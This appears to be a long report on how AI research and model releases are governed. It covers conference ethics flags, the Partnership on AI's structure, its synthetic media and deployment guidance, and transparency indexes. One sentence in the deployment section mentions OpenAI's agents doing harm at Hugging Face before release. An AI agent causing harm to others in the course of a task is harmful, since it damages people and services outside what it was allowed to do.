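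In 217 cases, the authors made no visible change related to the concern. In another 153, they mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a paragraph on limitations. They changed methods or procedures in only 76 papers, or 17 percent, for example by adding a safety test, removing people's identifiers or tightening access to data. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. One author told the researchers that peer review was closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the work.

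Many of the NeurIPS flags turned out to be unfounded, so some of the 83 percent who left their methods unchanged probably had no real danger to address. The sample also leaves out accepted papers, where a conference can insist on changes, and projects that were abandoned because of a flag. On the other hand, some of the 76 changes may have had nothing to do with the reviewers. Even so, the result suggests that a warning has much less effect once the authors leave the conference that issued it.

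Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper. An independent ethics reviewer at the new conference could then reassess the concern. Conferences would need to agree on little more than a form and a few categories of concern, which is much easier than agreeing on which research is too dangerous to publish. Nishi and colleagues also want conferences to review plans before researchers collect data, as Stanford does.

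### What the Partnership asked for

The Partnership on AI spent two years discussing risky research with people across the field before it published six best-practice recommendations in May 2021. They concern the "downstream consequences" of research, such as accidents and malicious use. The Partnership's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) asks individual researchers to state what their work adds, why they did it, what harm might follow, and how much computing power they used, which helps others estimate who could afford to copy the work. It also asks researchers to discuss possible harms with colleagues throughout a project. The Partnership suggests matching the effort to the size of the advance, so a small improvement might need only a short statement that cites earlier work.

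Research leaders in companies and universities should review possible harms from the first idea onwards and praise staff who point them out. For conferences and journals, the Partnership recommends two separate judgments. Ordinary reviewers should assess how seriously the authors have thought about harm. A mixed group of experts should decide whether the work is too risky to publish in full. This group should also consider removing some details, releasing the work in stages or giving the code only to vetted people. The judgments should be separate because authors who expect rejection for admitting a risk will learn to hide it.

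Conferences have done the most of what the Partnership recommended, though it cannot take much of the credit. NeurIPS set up its ethics review in 2020 and announced its checklist about six weeks before the recommendations appeared. ACL Rolling Review, the shared review system for language technology conferences, later based its own checklist largely on the NeurIPS one. Since 2025, authors' answers have appeared alongside accepted papers, as ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). The answers cover computing resources and potential impacts, two of the things the Partnership wanted researchers to report. NeurIPS has adopted the separate expert group for ethics review, but the group can only advise on decisions.

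Stanford's panel is a good example of the early review that the Partnership wanted from research leaders, but it too began before the Partnership asked for it. Outsiders have almost no way to measure whether managers now praise colleagues who find problems.

The Partnership left for later the harder task of sorting AI research into risk levels like those that biology laboratories use. For instance, research that makes a harmful activity much easier at scale might need closer scrutiny. Without shared levels, conferences struggle to set consistent policies on what to publish. The Partnership called its recommendations a first step, and its later guidance deals with the release of AI models.

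### Research that nobody submits

Suppose researchers at Alder, a hypothetical AI developer, find a cheap way to remove the safeguards from other companies' models. If they submit the method to NeurIPS, a reviewer may flag it and an ethics reviewer may suggest withholding the code. But no conference reviewer will assess the method if they publish it in a blog post or use it only internally.

Conference rules apply to some company research. Almost two in five of the NeurIPS papers that Ashurst and colleagues studied had at least one author from industry. But companies choose which papers to submit, and stricter rules give them more reason to publish elsewhere. Conferences also have no say over commercial launches, so their rules would not have required OpenAI to submit GPT-6.1 Astra for review.

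The Partnership tried to cover this gap by counting blog posts and released code as publication and by asking company managers to run their own reviews. It also asked them to explain publicly how those reviews work, noting in 2021 that companies rarely gave details. It warns on its page *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* that a rival may launch a similar system while a careful company is still working on safeguards. A company might also claim to withhold research for safety when it really wants to protect a trade secret. Outsiders would struggle to tell the difference because they see only that the research is missing.

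Some companies have gone further than the law requires. Microsoft has had a research ethics programme since 2013 that considers effects on communities as well as on the people being studied. Stanford (2023) said that several major technology companies were using its review as a model. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could make new staff positions conditional on a review, much as HAI does with grants. This arrangement would be weaker inside a company because HAI depends little on any single project and can wait, whereas the managers who assign staff to a commercial project usually want its results.

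## How the Partnership on AI is organised and what it can require

Several large AI developers founded the Partnership on AI, fund it and have directors on its board. It was therefore partly advising its own founders when it asked companies to review risky research. These ties let it bring the developers' staff together with their critics, but it has no power over what they release.

### From a few companies to 150 partners

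Researchers from Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced the Partnership in New York on 28 September 2016. Their press release, reproduced in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), described a non-profit that would improve public understanding of AI and recommend best practices on subjects such as fairness, privacy and reliability. The companies would supply money and research staff, and outsiders would hold half the board seats. The Partnership did not intend to lobby governments. Its interim co-chairs were Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind (Conn, 2016).

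Fortune (2016) noted that the Partnership's founders were increasingly using AI to compete with one another. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) hoped the group would break down barriers between their AI teams and build "new models of open collaboration and accountability".

The Partnership on AI's *Tenets* sets out eight principles that members "believe in and endeavor to uphold". Members will seek to ensure that AI benefits as many people as possible, and they believe that AI research should be accountable to a broad range of people. They will work to make the technology robust and secure, and they oppose uses that would violate human rights or international conventions. The tenet on reliability doesn't say how much testing is enough, so a company that tests a new model for two days could endorse it, as could one that tests for two months.

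Apple at first refused to join but did so in January 2017. Six non-profits joined with it, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the MacArthur Foundation and OpenAI, which was then a non-profit laboratory (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2017). Another 22 organisations followed in May, 14 of them non-profits. These non-profits included UNICEF, Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online (Associations Now, 2017). The Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* still lists UNICEF as a partner, but not Human Rights Watch or the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

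Membership has still grown, passing 150 organisations in more than 20 countries by July 2026, according to the Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026). The Partnership announced one group of ten new members that included the Korea AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

The Partnership on AI's 2025 list of partners includes OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple. Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) are not on that list or among five newer partners the Partnership has since announced. The Partnership therefore includes most of the large American technology companies but not all the American developers of frontier models.

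### Who pays and who decides

The Partnership on AI is a tax-exempt American charity. It began with multi-year grants from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google and DeepMind, IBM, and Microsoft. The Partnership reported that companies still provided 53 percent of its revenue in 2025 and philanthropic foundations the other 47 percent. It spent 79 percent of its money on programmes, research and policy. Its tax filings for 2019 to 2024 are on its website.

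The main corporate gifts must go towards general running costs. The Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* explains that this rule is meant to stop funders from steering particular projects. Microsoft, for example, could not make its gift conditional on a favourable report about chatbots. But it could still decide not to give next year, and the Partnership has to take that into account because half its income comes from companies.

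The Partnership's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and from non-profit organisations. If every director votes, neither side can win without at least one vote from the other, so the non-profits cannot impose a duty that all the companies oppose. Google and DeepMind share a seat. In 2025 the chair was Jerremy Holland, Apple's director of AI research, and the new directors were Helen King of Google DeepMind and Christina Colclough of The Why Not Lab.

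Directors approve the organisation's strategy and its new members. They don't decide what a particular project concludes, so a director from Meta has no formal power to remove a recommendation that would cost Meta money. Staff do most of the detailed work with steering committees, small groups of invited partners and other experts. In 2025 the Partnership added committees for Europe and for businesses that use AI, along with a standing council of researchers to advise on the quality and independence of its work. A separate policy committee has 20 members, including people from Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (a campaign group) and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries).

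A topic has to pass several tests before it becomes a programme of work. The Partnership on AI's *How We Work* says staff consider whether they have the skills and data to make recommendations, whether the subject needs a public voice, and whether partners are committed to it, for example through funding or active participation. The last test is sensible, since guidance that no company helped to write may be impractical. But it also gives companies some influence over the agenda, which the rules on gifts and directors do not remove. Companies can make a subject they dislike harder to pursue by showing little interest in it.

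The Partnership's guidance on synthetic media (AI-generated pictures, sound and video) shows how a discussion becomes a published document. Staff began work on the subject in 2019 and drafted the text from January 2022 to January 2023. A steering committee and a working group each met every two weeks. Staff also held three meetings with a wider group of members, spoke to organisations individually and invited public comments. More than 50 organisations helped refine the text, but the Partnership had the most control over its wording.

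This procedure lets staff publish advice that some members dislike. However, a company can spend a year in the working group without agreeing to follow the result. The Partnership has to ask for that agreement separately, and it relies on companies to adopt most of its guidance voluntarily.

### What a member has to do

Suppose Alder, the invented developer from earlier sections, wants to join. It applies, the board approves the application, and Alder makes an annual contribution. As a member, it is expected to endorse the tenets. Its staff can attend quarterly meetings, join workshops and volunteer for a pilot, in which an organisation tries a recommendation and reports what happened.

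Membership does not require Alder to adopt the Partnership's guidance, submit a model for review or publish test results. If Alder ignored every recommendation and released a risky model, it would face no penalty under the published terms. Other members could criticise it, which might make meetings uncomfortable for its staff. That pressure may influence a company that values its reputation with researchers and campaigners, but it will have little effect on one that is already willing to ignore them.

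The digital rights group Access Now came to a similar view after about a year as a member. When it joined, it hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" and warned that ethical principles needed binding safeguards. VentureBeat (2020) reported its resignation. In its letter to the Partnership's leaders, Access Now wrote that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" there. The group also wrote that it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically.

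Access Now was also campaigning for an outright ban on face recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and it accepted that the Partnership's publications could not match that position. The Partnership depends on agreement between companies and their critics, so it would struggle to recommend banning products that some of its members sell.

The complaint about influence is more serious because it concerns the Partnership's own purpose. Access Now gave no examples in its letter, and a year is a short time to change a large company. Other rights groups stayed, including the ACLU and Article 19, which were still partners in 2025. That shows only that they find membership worthwhile, which could be true even if companies seldom take their advice.

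Baidu left in 2020 for a different stated reason. IndiaAI reported that it blamed financial constraints, said talks about renewal were continuing and still supported the Partnership's aims. The search company had joined in October 2018 as the Partnership on AI's first Chinese member, and *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI* pointed out that its departure left the group without a Chinese presence. Relations between the United States and China were worsening at the time, so politics may have played a part, though Baidu did not say so.

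The Partnership has since recruited Concordia AI, a safety organisation with offices in Beijing and Singapore. But its 2025 membership list includes no major Chinese model developer, so even if a best practice suited every member, their competitors in China would not have agreed to it.

### The synthetic media framework

The Partnership has asked for more than endorsement in one area, synthetic media. In February 2023 it published *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, a set of 20 practices for organisations that build the tools, create the content or distribute it. Much of the advice concerns disclosure, which can be direct or indirect. A caption telling viewers that AI made a video is direct disclosure. Indirect disclosure is information inside the file, such as a secure record of its origin, that a platform's software can read.

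Builders should "make best efforts" to include these hidden signals. Platforms should disclose synthetic content when they confidently detect it, and publishers should make sure the people shown in it have consented. Builders and distributors should also publish a policy and try to enforce it. The wording leaves room for judgment, partly because nobody had a reliable way to make the signals survive tampering.

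Organisations signed up to this framework by name. *Industry Leaders and Advocates Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media* lists the ten launch supporters, which included OpenAI, Adobe, TikTok, the BBC and the dating app Bumble. Google, Meta and Microsoft joined later, according to Meedan, a technology non-profit that also signed. *PAI Welcomes Diverse Cohort of Partners to Synthetic Media Framework* introduces five more organisations, which brought the total to 18.

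Each supporter agreed to attend meetings and contribute a case every year about applying the framework to a real problem. The Partnership would not audit or certify anyone. Its online guide, *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, describes the framework as "like a constitution, not a set of laws". This slightly overstates the framework's force, since courts can enforce a constitution.

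All 18 supporters delivered a case, which is a good result for a scheme with no penalty. Ten cases appeared in March 2024, along with one about elections that the Partnership wrote itself. Five more followed that November, and the last three in 2025. The original terms asked for a case every year, but the online guide lists only one from each supporter. OpenAI and Adobe signed in February 2023, so they should have produced more than one by the end of 2025. In its 2025 annual report, the Partnership called the last three cases "the final round".

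The cases were most useful where organisations described an actual decision. The BBC used AI to swap the faces of interviewees who needed anonymity. CBC News, the Canadian broadcaster, considered using AI to hide a source's identity but decided against it. The Partnership on AI's *From Principles to Practices* (2024) links CBC's decision to the software provider's failure to take responsibility for moderating content. Both broadcasters had signed the same framework, which let each weigh the risks for itself.

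Several companies described problems they could not solve alone. Bumble wanted to catch fake profile pictures, and TikTok wanted to label AI-generated videos. Both said their work would be easier if makers of image and video generators put signals in the files. Adobe and OpenAI had begun to do so, using a shared technical standard called C2PA. If another generator leaves the signals out, TikTok has to guess from the video itself. A common rule is particularly valuable here because one company's compliance makes another company's checks work better.

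Synthesia, which makes AI video software, had started blocking some videos before users could create them. It explained how it handled doubtful material, including misleading videos about sexual health and cryptocurrency. Other organisations acknowledged a conflict between safety and creative freedom but gave no comparable examples. The Partnership concluded that voluntary commitments alone would not guarantee that companies documented such decisions.

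Creators objected when Meta labelled their pictures as made with AI after they had made only minor edits, and Meta changed its approach in response. Claire Leibowicz, who led the Partnership's media work, concluded in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?* that people care less about whether AI was used on a picture than about whether the edit changed its meaning or deceived them. The episode is a good reason to try out a standard before making it compulsory, since a strict duty to label every use of AI would have spread the mistake.

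Labels also have little effect on some of the worst material. Researchers at Stanford and the child safety group Thorn examined AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, whose makers have no reason to label them. A label may help investigators decide which images to look at first, but it does not prevent the abuse. The Partnership on AI (2024), which published these cases, recommended that companies combine disclosure with other measures to reduce harm.

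After all the cases had been submitted, *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2025) recommended stronger practices than the supporters had signed up to. It called for organisations to publish regular compliance reports, run internal audits and consider outside verification where the stakes are high. It also called for the industry to agree on which edits are important enough to disclose. The paper acknowledged that its evidence came from a limited sample.

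The sample was also weak because the companies wrote about themselves and nobody audited their accounts, so a company could leave out an embarrassing decision. The cases are therefore better evidence of the problems companies face than of how often they follow the framework. Leibowicz said that Meta, Google and OpenAI had referred to the framework in developing their policies, and that the BBC and CBC had used it to write their own principles. This claim comes from the person who ran the project, though the two broadcasters' cases support part of it. It is still hard to know what the broadcasters would have done without the framework.

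A similar reporting duty could still work for safety reviews of AI models. OpenAI explained the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra in general terms but gave no scores. Developers could agree to publish a yearly account of a difficult release decision, including the evidence that nearly changed it. The Partnership's separate guidance on releasing models covers the practices such an account could describe, but someone outside the company would still need to check the account.

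### A common baseline at the United Nations

Rebecca Finlay, the Partnership's chief executive, co-led the session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Her co-lead was Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's minister for science and technology. The session was one of four thematic panels (Jefford, 2026). Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

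A week earlier, in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) compared AI policy to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits or crash tests. Finlay's preferred model was the International Civil Aviation Organization, which governments created in 1944 to replace a patchwork of national rules. The example supports the case for common rules, but it also shows the limits of the Partnership's power. The aviation body's member governments can turn its standards into national law, whereas the Partnership can only persuade governments to build something similar for AI.

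During the Dialogue, the Partnership on AI (2026) announced two projects to find out whether organisations keep their promises. Companies and others will record their actions and results on a website, the Global AI Progress Hub, which should open to the public in spring 2027. An annual report will assess this evidence. Finlay said the field had plenty of principles but lacked "a verified, shared baseline" of good practice. The hub will have to avoid the weakness of the synthetic media cases, in which organisations supplied the evidence about themselves. Independent checking matters more because some partners are helping to pay for the work.

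The Partnership on AI's *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026* calls for two of the things a shared baseline would need, a public collection of tested evaluations and agreement among governments to recognise one another's audits and certificates. If Canada accepted a safety test that Alder had passed in Korea, Alder would not have to repeat it. But Canada would want to know who ran the test and what score counted as a pass.

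In September, Finlay and Bogantes Zamora called on the UN to develop a "common reference baseline for safety", grounded in human rights law (Finlay, 2026, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*). They wanted the UN to build it from existing material, including the OECD's AI principles, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the safety commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Their list also included technical standards from the International Organization for Standardization and NIST, but not the Partnership's own guidance.

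This is a more political role than the founders described in 2016, when they said the organisation did not intend to lobby. The Partnership on AI's *About Us* still says that it is not an advocacy organisation. Finlay and a government minister together asked the UN for common rules, which is different from seeking favours for member companies, but the Partnership now has a public position on what governments should do.

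Starting from existing documents would save time and let countries keep rules that already work, but it would not settle the hardest disagreement, which is over when a model should fail. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want independent testers to check new systems against "agreed thresholds" before release, but many of the documents they would draw on give general principles. NIST's framework, for example, sets no risk tolerance, so adding it to the baseline would not give testers a threshold to apply.

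## The Partnership's guidance on releasing models and how far companies follow it

The Partnership's guidance on releasing models is more specific than the general principles that Finlay and Bogantes Zamora recommended to the United Nations. The Partnership on AI (2023) published its Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment for comment on 24 October 2023, a week before a British summit on AI safety, and described it as "guidelines for voluntary action". In 2024 it extended the guidance to businesses that modify, host or build on other developers' models. The Partnership's staff have since twice reviewed what leading developers tell the public after a release, and found large gaps both times.

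### Choosing a list of practices

On the Partnership's web page, *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a developer first places its model at one of three levels of capability. The lowest level covers narrow tools such as music generators. The middle level covers chatbots, image generators and code-writing tools, along with scientific models that someone could misuse. The highest level, "paradigm-shifting or frontier", covers models that go well beyond the current state of the art. A developer that can't decide between two levels should choose the higher one.

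The developer then chooses a type of release. Under open access, anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that a user needs to run it. Under restricted access, customers use the model through the developer's website or a controlled connection to its servers. In closed development, only staff and a few outside testers can use the model. In a research release, the developer shares it mainly to demonstrate an idea. The developer should work through the guidance again after a major update, such as adding video to a text model.

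The page then displays up to 22 guidelines. Most have baseline practices, the suggested minimum, and recommended practices, which go further. For a music generator that anyone can download, monitoring after release is only recommended, and reading users' comments on a site such as GitHub might be enough. For a frontier model under restricted access, continuous monitoring is part of the minimum.

This scaling is sensible, but developers classify their own models and nobody checks the result. The Partnership's web page lists ChatGPT and Claude as examples of the middle level. Yet one sign of a frontier model is that its developer lets it carry out commands or act directly in the world, which many chatbots can now do. The Partnership tells developers on the web page to consider whether any such sign applies, but says in its printed checklists that a model "could be" frontier if it meets "at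 least some" of them. A company that wanted a shorter checklist could therefore argue that its model is not frontier.

### The same model in the office and on sale

Suppose Alder, the invented developer, trains a frontier model and at first uses it only in a coding assistant for its own engineers. The Partnership on AI gives eight guidelines for this case. Alder should look for new kinds of risk, start with smaller versions and test them as it scales up, and protect the model from theft. It should set up a risk management process, including rules on when not to release a model, and run its own safety evaluations. It should also commission red-teaming, partly from independent experts. The other two guidelines cover fair pay for the people who label training data and the model's environmental impact.

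Six months later, Alder decides to sell access to the same model. All 22 guidelines now apply, according to the restricted-access checklist in the Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. The table lists the 14 that did not apply before.

| Stage | Added guideline | What Alder should do at a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | "Pre-systems card" | Describe the planned training data, tests and safety work before research begins |
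| Before release | External evaluation | Give outside researchers enough access, computing power and time to test the model, and consult independent auditors |
| Before release | Public reporting | Publish the model's "key ingredients", test results, limits and risks |
| Before release | Documentation for other developers | Explain suitable uses and how to build on the model safely |
| Before release | Safeguards against misuse | Prohibit harmful uses, check who customers are and filter content |
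| After release | Monitoring | Watch for misuse, unfairness and unintended uses |
| After release | Incident reporting | Open a secure channel for reports, and notify regulators and partners of critical incidents |
| After release | Decommissioning | Set criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring the model |
| After release | Transparency reporting | Help to develop a common format for reports on usage and violations |
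| Throughout | Outside inspection | Disclose enough about the model and its data for independent assessment |
| Throughout | Human rights | Assess likely effects on human rights before release |
| Throughout | Feedback | Give customers and other users a clear way to report problems |
| Throughout | Synthetic content | Provide visible labels and hidden signals for AI-generated material |
| Throughout | Jobs | Set a threshold for severe labour market risks and assess the model against it |

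Some of these additions are needed only when a company has customers. Alder, for example, doesn't need to write documentation for outside developers if there are none. But monitoring and incident reporting matter even without customers, because a model can do harm before anyone sells it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A company following only the list for closed development would have no guideline on monitoring a model in use or reporting such an incident.

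The pre-systems card also comes at the wrong point. Alder should write it before research begins, but the card appears only on the list for a model that Alder will offer to customers. If Alder decides after training to offer the model, it is too late to comply. The boundary between the two lists is unclear. The checklists describe the closed case as a model built into products "without public release", whereas the web page limits it to staff and outside testers. A developer that puts a model inside a consumer app without selling the model itself could claim the shorter list under the checklists' looser description.

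Several of the most useful practices are recommended but not part of the minimum. Under restricted access, Alder should help design a format for reports on usage and violations, but publishing these reports is optional, as is writing a safety case before development. The Partnership also sets no passing score for any test, so Alder still decides for itself when to hold the model back.

### Who wrote the guidance

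A Partnership committee on safety-critical AI began discussions in 2022, and the project formally started in April 2023 with a workshop that IBM co-hosted. Madhulika Srikumar, the Partnership's lead on AI safety, ran the project with people from more than 40 institutions. The working group included staff from Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Anthropic, which was not listed as a Partnership member in 2025. Its other members came from research and policy groups, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI, The Future Society and a cybersecurity centre at Berkeley.

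The developers' staff helped write most of the steps a company would need to take, but their employers did not promise to take them. The Partnership states on its web page that the guidance should not be read as the view of any contributor or organisation. Executives from Meta, Microsoft and IBM praised it at the launch, mostly for its breadth and the way the Partnership had consulted people. Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union called it a critical contribution to public discussion but said the country urgently needed updated regulation. The Partnership agrees that the guidance does not replace regulation.

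Some of the same companies have made a firmer commitment on the narrower subject of child safety. Developers that adopted a set of child-safety principles also agreed to report their progress regularly, according to Thorn's *Safety by Design Annual Progress Report* (2025). The first annual report covered Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. Preventing child abuse is easier to agree on than how much a developer should reveal about its training data, so this is limited evidence that companies would sign up to all 22 guidelines. But it suggests that the Partnership could get companies to agree to report on a few of them.

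In the 2023 version of its guidance, the Partnership on AI planned for a group of organisations to apply the guidance and produce yearly cases or analysis, similar to its synthetic media scheme. So far, the main public evidence of how far companies follow the guidance has come from the Partnership's own staff, who compare companies' published documents with a list of practices.

### When anyone can download the model

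A developer loses most of its control over a model once it publishes the weights. The 2024 extension therefore divides 15 measures among the businesses that handle an open model.

Suppose Alder publishes the weights of a general-purpose model. A university team trains it further on medical texts, a website hosts the result, and a software company uses it to build a chatbot for clinics. Alder should have filtered its training data and tested whether someone could remove the model's safeguards. The Partnership on AI suggests that Alder could also release the model to a small group first, because after open release it will "in effect be unable to decommission" systems that others build.

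The university team is a model adapter, so it should add protections that suit medical use. It might filter dangerous advice, check the new version for bias and set up a way to respond to problems. It should also try to preserve Alder's original safeguards, which further training can weaken. Adapters share some of Alder's other work, such as evaluating the model and writing guidance for the next developer.

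A hosting site like Hugging Face or GitHub should handle complaints about the models it hosts, consider whether their documentation is adequate, and act against users who break its rules. It can suspend accounts or make harmful models harder to find. It could also check documentation before accepting an upload, but the Partnership warns that this would work poorly for software that changes constantly and might make the site more like a publisher than a neutral platform.

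The software company has the clearest view of what happens in the clinics. It should filter the chatbot's answers, tell patients that they are talking to a machine, watch for misuse and respond to complaints. It should also share what it learns, because Alder may otherwise never hear that its model gave a patient the wrong dose.

The Partnership acknowledges that these measures can easily fail. A hosting site can discipline the registered user who uploads a harmful model, but it has little control over people who download the model and run it on their own computers. A licence that bans harmful uses is hard to enforce and may push users towards models without such a ban. Reliable watermarks for text did not exist at the time for either open or closed models, and someone running an open model can skip the watermarking step.

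The open-model checklist also does not separate baseline practices from recommended ones, and much of it describes what a business "can" or "could" do. That may be realistic for a small team of volunteers, but it makes compliance almost impossible to judge, because a host that considers checking uploads and decides against it has arguably followed the advice.

### What companies disclosed in 2024

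Pratt and Tanjaya's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* was the Partnership's first systematic check of how far companies follow its guidance. It covered 12 developers as of November 2024, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, and looked for 18 activities under four practices: sharing information about usage, supporting research on a model's effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback.

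They rated an activity "high" if at least seven of the 12 developers did it, "medium" if four to six did, and "low" if one to three did or if developers had done it only in part. They left one activity unrated because it did not depend mainly on the developers. Of the other 17, they rated two high, four medium and eight low. They found no developer doing the remaining three, which were building tools to share activity logs with trusted outsiders, tracking models through watermarks or other identifiers, and systematically reporting AI incidents to a third party.

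Developers did best at explaining how users could send feedback and at announcing resources for research on social effects. Pratt and Tanjaya found significant progress only where developers had business reasons for it, such as using feedback to train their next model. The research rating is less impressive than it seems because a developer could earn credit by disclosing a funding commitment before anyone had produced a result.

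Many developers watched for abuse, but few published summaries of what they found. A company may worry about being sued or giving rivals useful information, and its contracts with business customers may forbid disclosure. Responsibility is often unclear too. If a hiring app rejects women unfairly, an applicant might complain to the app's maker, which must confirm the problem and report it to the developer of the underlying model. Each business can blame another, which Pratt and Tanjaya call "finger-pointing".

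The researchers had to rely mostly on public documents. They asked the developers to check the findings, but OpenAI, Mistral, Inflection and Stability AI did not respond. They also did not assess how well the companies' practices worked, so a company whose monitoring catches nearly every case of fraud could get the same credit as one that misses most of them. The results are good evidence of what developers disclosed, but much weaker evidence of what they did in private.

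NIST cited the review in a report, according to the Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). Pratt and Tanjaya did not expect voluntary action to be enough. They urged governments to consider rules where companies' incentives conflict with the public interest, and to design national systems for monitoring AI incidents by March 2026. Their examples included the American road safety agency, which studies samples of police crash reports and so can compare thousands of crashes without waiting for carmakers to volunteer data.

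### The 2026 transparency report

In April 2026 the Partnership published a second review, covering 13 developers and 19 activities under the same four practices. Its staff read more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) lists the developers as Alibaba, the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The Partnership dropped two developers from the earlier review and added Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek, which gave the new review some coverage of China.

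The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) separates "practice leaders" from the rest of the field. The table shows its results beside the 2024 ratings.

| Practice | Adoption in November 2024 | Leaders' progress, 2025–2026 | Other developers' progress, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage information | Two activities low, two absent | Significant | Limited or moderate |
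| Research on social effects | One high, one medium, three low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Incidents and violations | Two medium, one low, one absent | Moderate | Limited |
| User feedback | One high, one medium, two low | Moderate | Moderate |

The Partnership's summary rates other developers' progress on usage information as "limited" in one place and "moderate" in another. The 2024 review also rated how many developers did something, while the 2026 review rated how much they had improved, so a company that had published nothing could make significant progress and still publish little.

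The clearest improvement was in information about how people use the models. Developers that run their own services can study this without exposing individual users, and Anthropic had set an early example by publishing analyses of the tasks people give Claude. The public also knew more about possible effects on jobs, including risks to entry-level workers. But developers had published no research on abuse of workers in their supply chains, and they reported environmental effects so inconsistently that the Partnership called for a standard.

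Companies report on harm much less consistently. Developers disclose cases of AI-generated or uploaded child sexual abuse material, but outsiders don't know how common most other kinds of misuse are. Companies voluntarily share information about some security incidents, and they invite feedback on security more than on broader safety problems. As a result, a parent whose child received dangerous advice may have no clear place to report it, even if a security researcher who finds a way to steal customers' data does.

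Even a precise figure can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. Anthropic can act against users for breaking its usage policy, its commercial terms or its rules on which countries it serves, so the total could include both someone writing malware and someone connecting from an unsupported country. It also doesn't show how much misuse Anthropic missed. A company with better detection would probably ban more accounts, and could look worse than a rival that hardly checks.

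Public documents also give an incomplete picture of what developers do, because developers increasingly share information in private. A developer might send a full incident report to a government and publish nothing, or publish a polished policy that its staff ignore. The Partnership accepts that some details should stay private, such as those that would expose users or a security weakness, but it argues that private disclosure alone cannot earn public trust.

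The two reviews also do not test most of the deployment guidance. They cover what happens after a release, so a developer could do well in them without writing a pre-systems card or letting outside researchers test its model beforehand. The reviews cannot show that the guidance caused any improvement, either. Anthropic had its own scientific and commercial reasons to study how people use Claude, and might have published the results without the Partnership's guidance.

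### A falling transparency score

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, also scores companies on disclosure. The researchers ask 100 questions about each developer and its main model and award one point for each adequate disclosure, so a high score does not mean that the model is safe. The questions cover training data, computing power, safety tests and usage, among other topics. Several overlap with the "key ingredients" that the Partnership wants developers to publish.

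*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The 12 companies other than IBM averaged about 35.

Part of the fall may come from changes in the Index. The researchers added questions about how developers acquire data, how people use their models and how developers monitor them. Suppose Alder answered 58 of the old questions well. If the researchers replaced 25 of those with questions on subjects it had never discussed, its score would drop to 33 even though it had not withdrawn any documents.

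The companies scored also changed, with xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek among the newcomers, but this probably explains less of the fall. Without the two lowest scorers, the average for the remaining 11 would rise only to about 45, still well below 58. A fair test of whether developers became more secretive would score the same companies on the same questions in both years. The scores are therefore better evidence that developers disclose too little now, when the average is 40, than that they disclosed much more before the 18-point drop.

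Seven companies, including IBM, Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted their own transparency reports for the 2025 Index, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The Index team prepared reports on the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Companies that wrote their own reports scored above average. They may be more open in general, or they may know where to find disclosures that an outsider would overlook.

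IBM helped write the Partnership's guidance and came first in the Index, but Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also had staff in the working group and all finished in the middle. The Index's researchers suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Companies that had signed the European Union's code of practice scored above average, perhaps because of the code or because more open companies were more willing to sign it.

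The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a more recent comparison, rates the same large developers more favourably. For information sharing, it gave Anthropic a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a B-, Meta a D+, and the other five companies, including Mistral and DeepSeek, a D or D-. The grades are based on ten indicators, which were chosen by an organisation that campaigns on AI risk and emphasise safety more than Stanford's questions do. They fit the Partnership's picture of a few leading companies and many that lag behind. The institute also found that even the leaders were retreating from earlier safety commitments.

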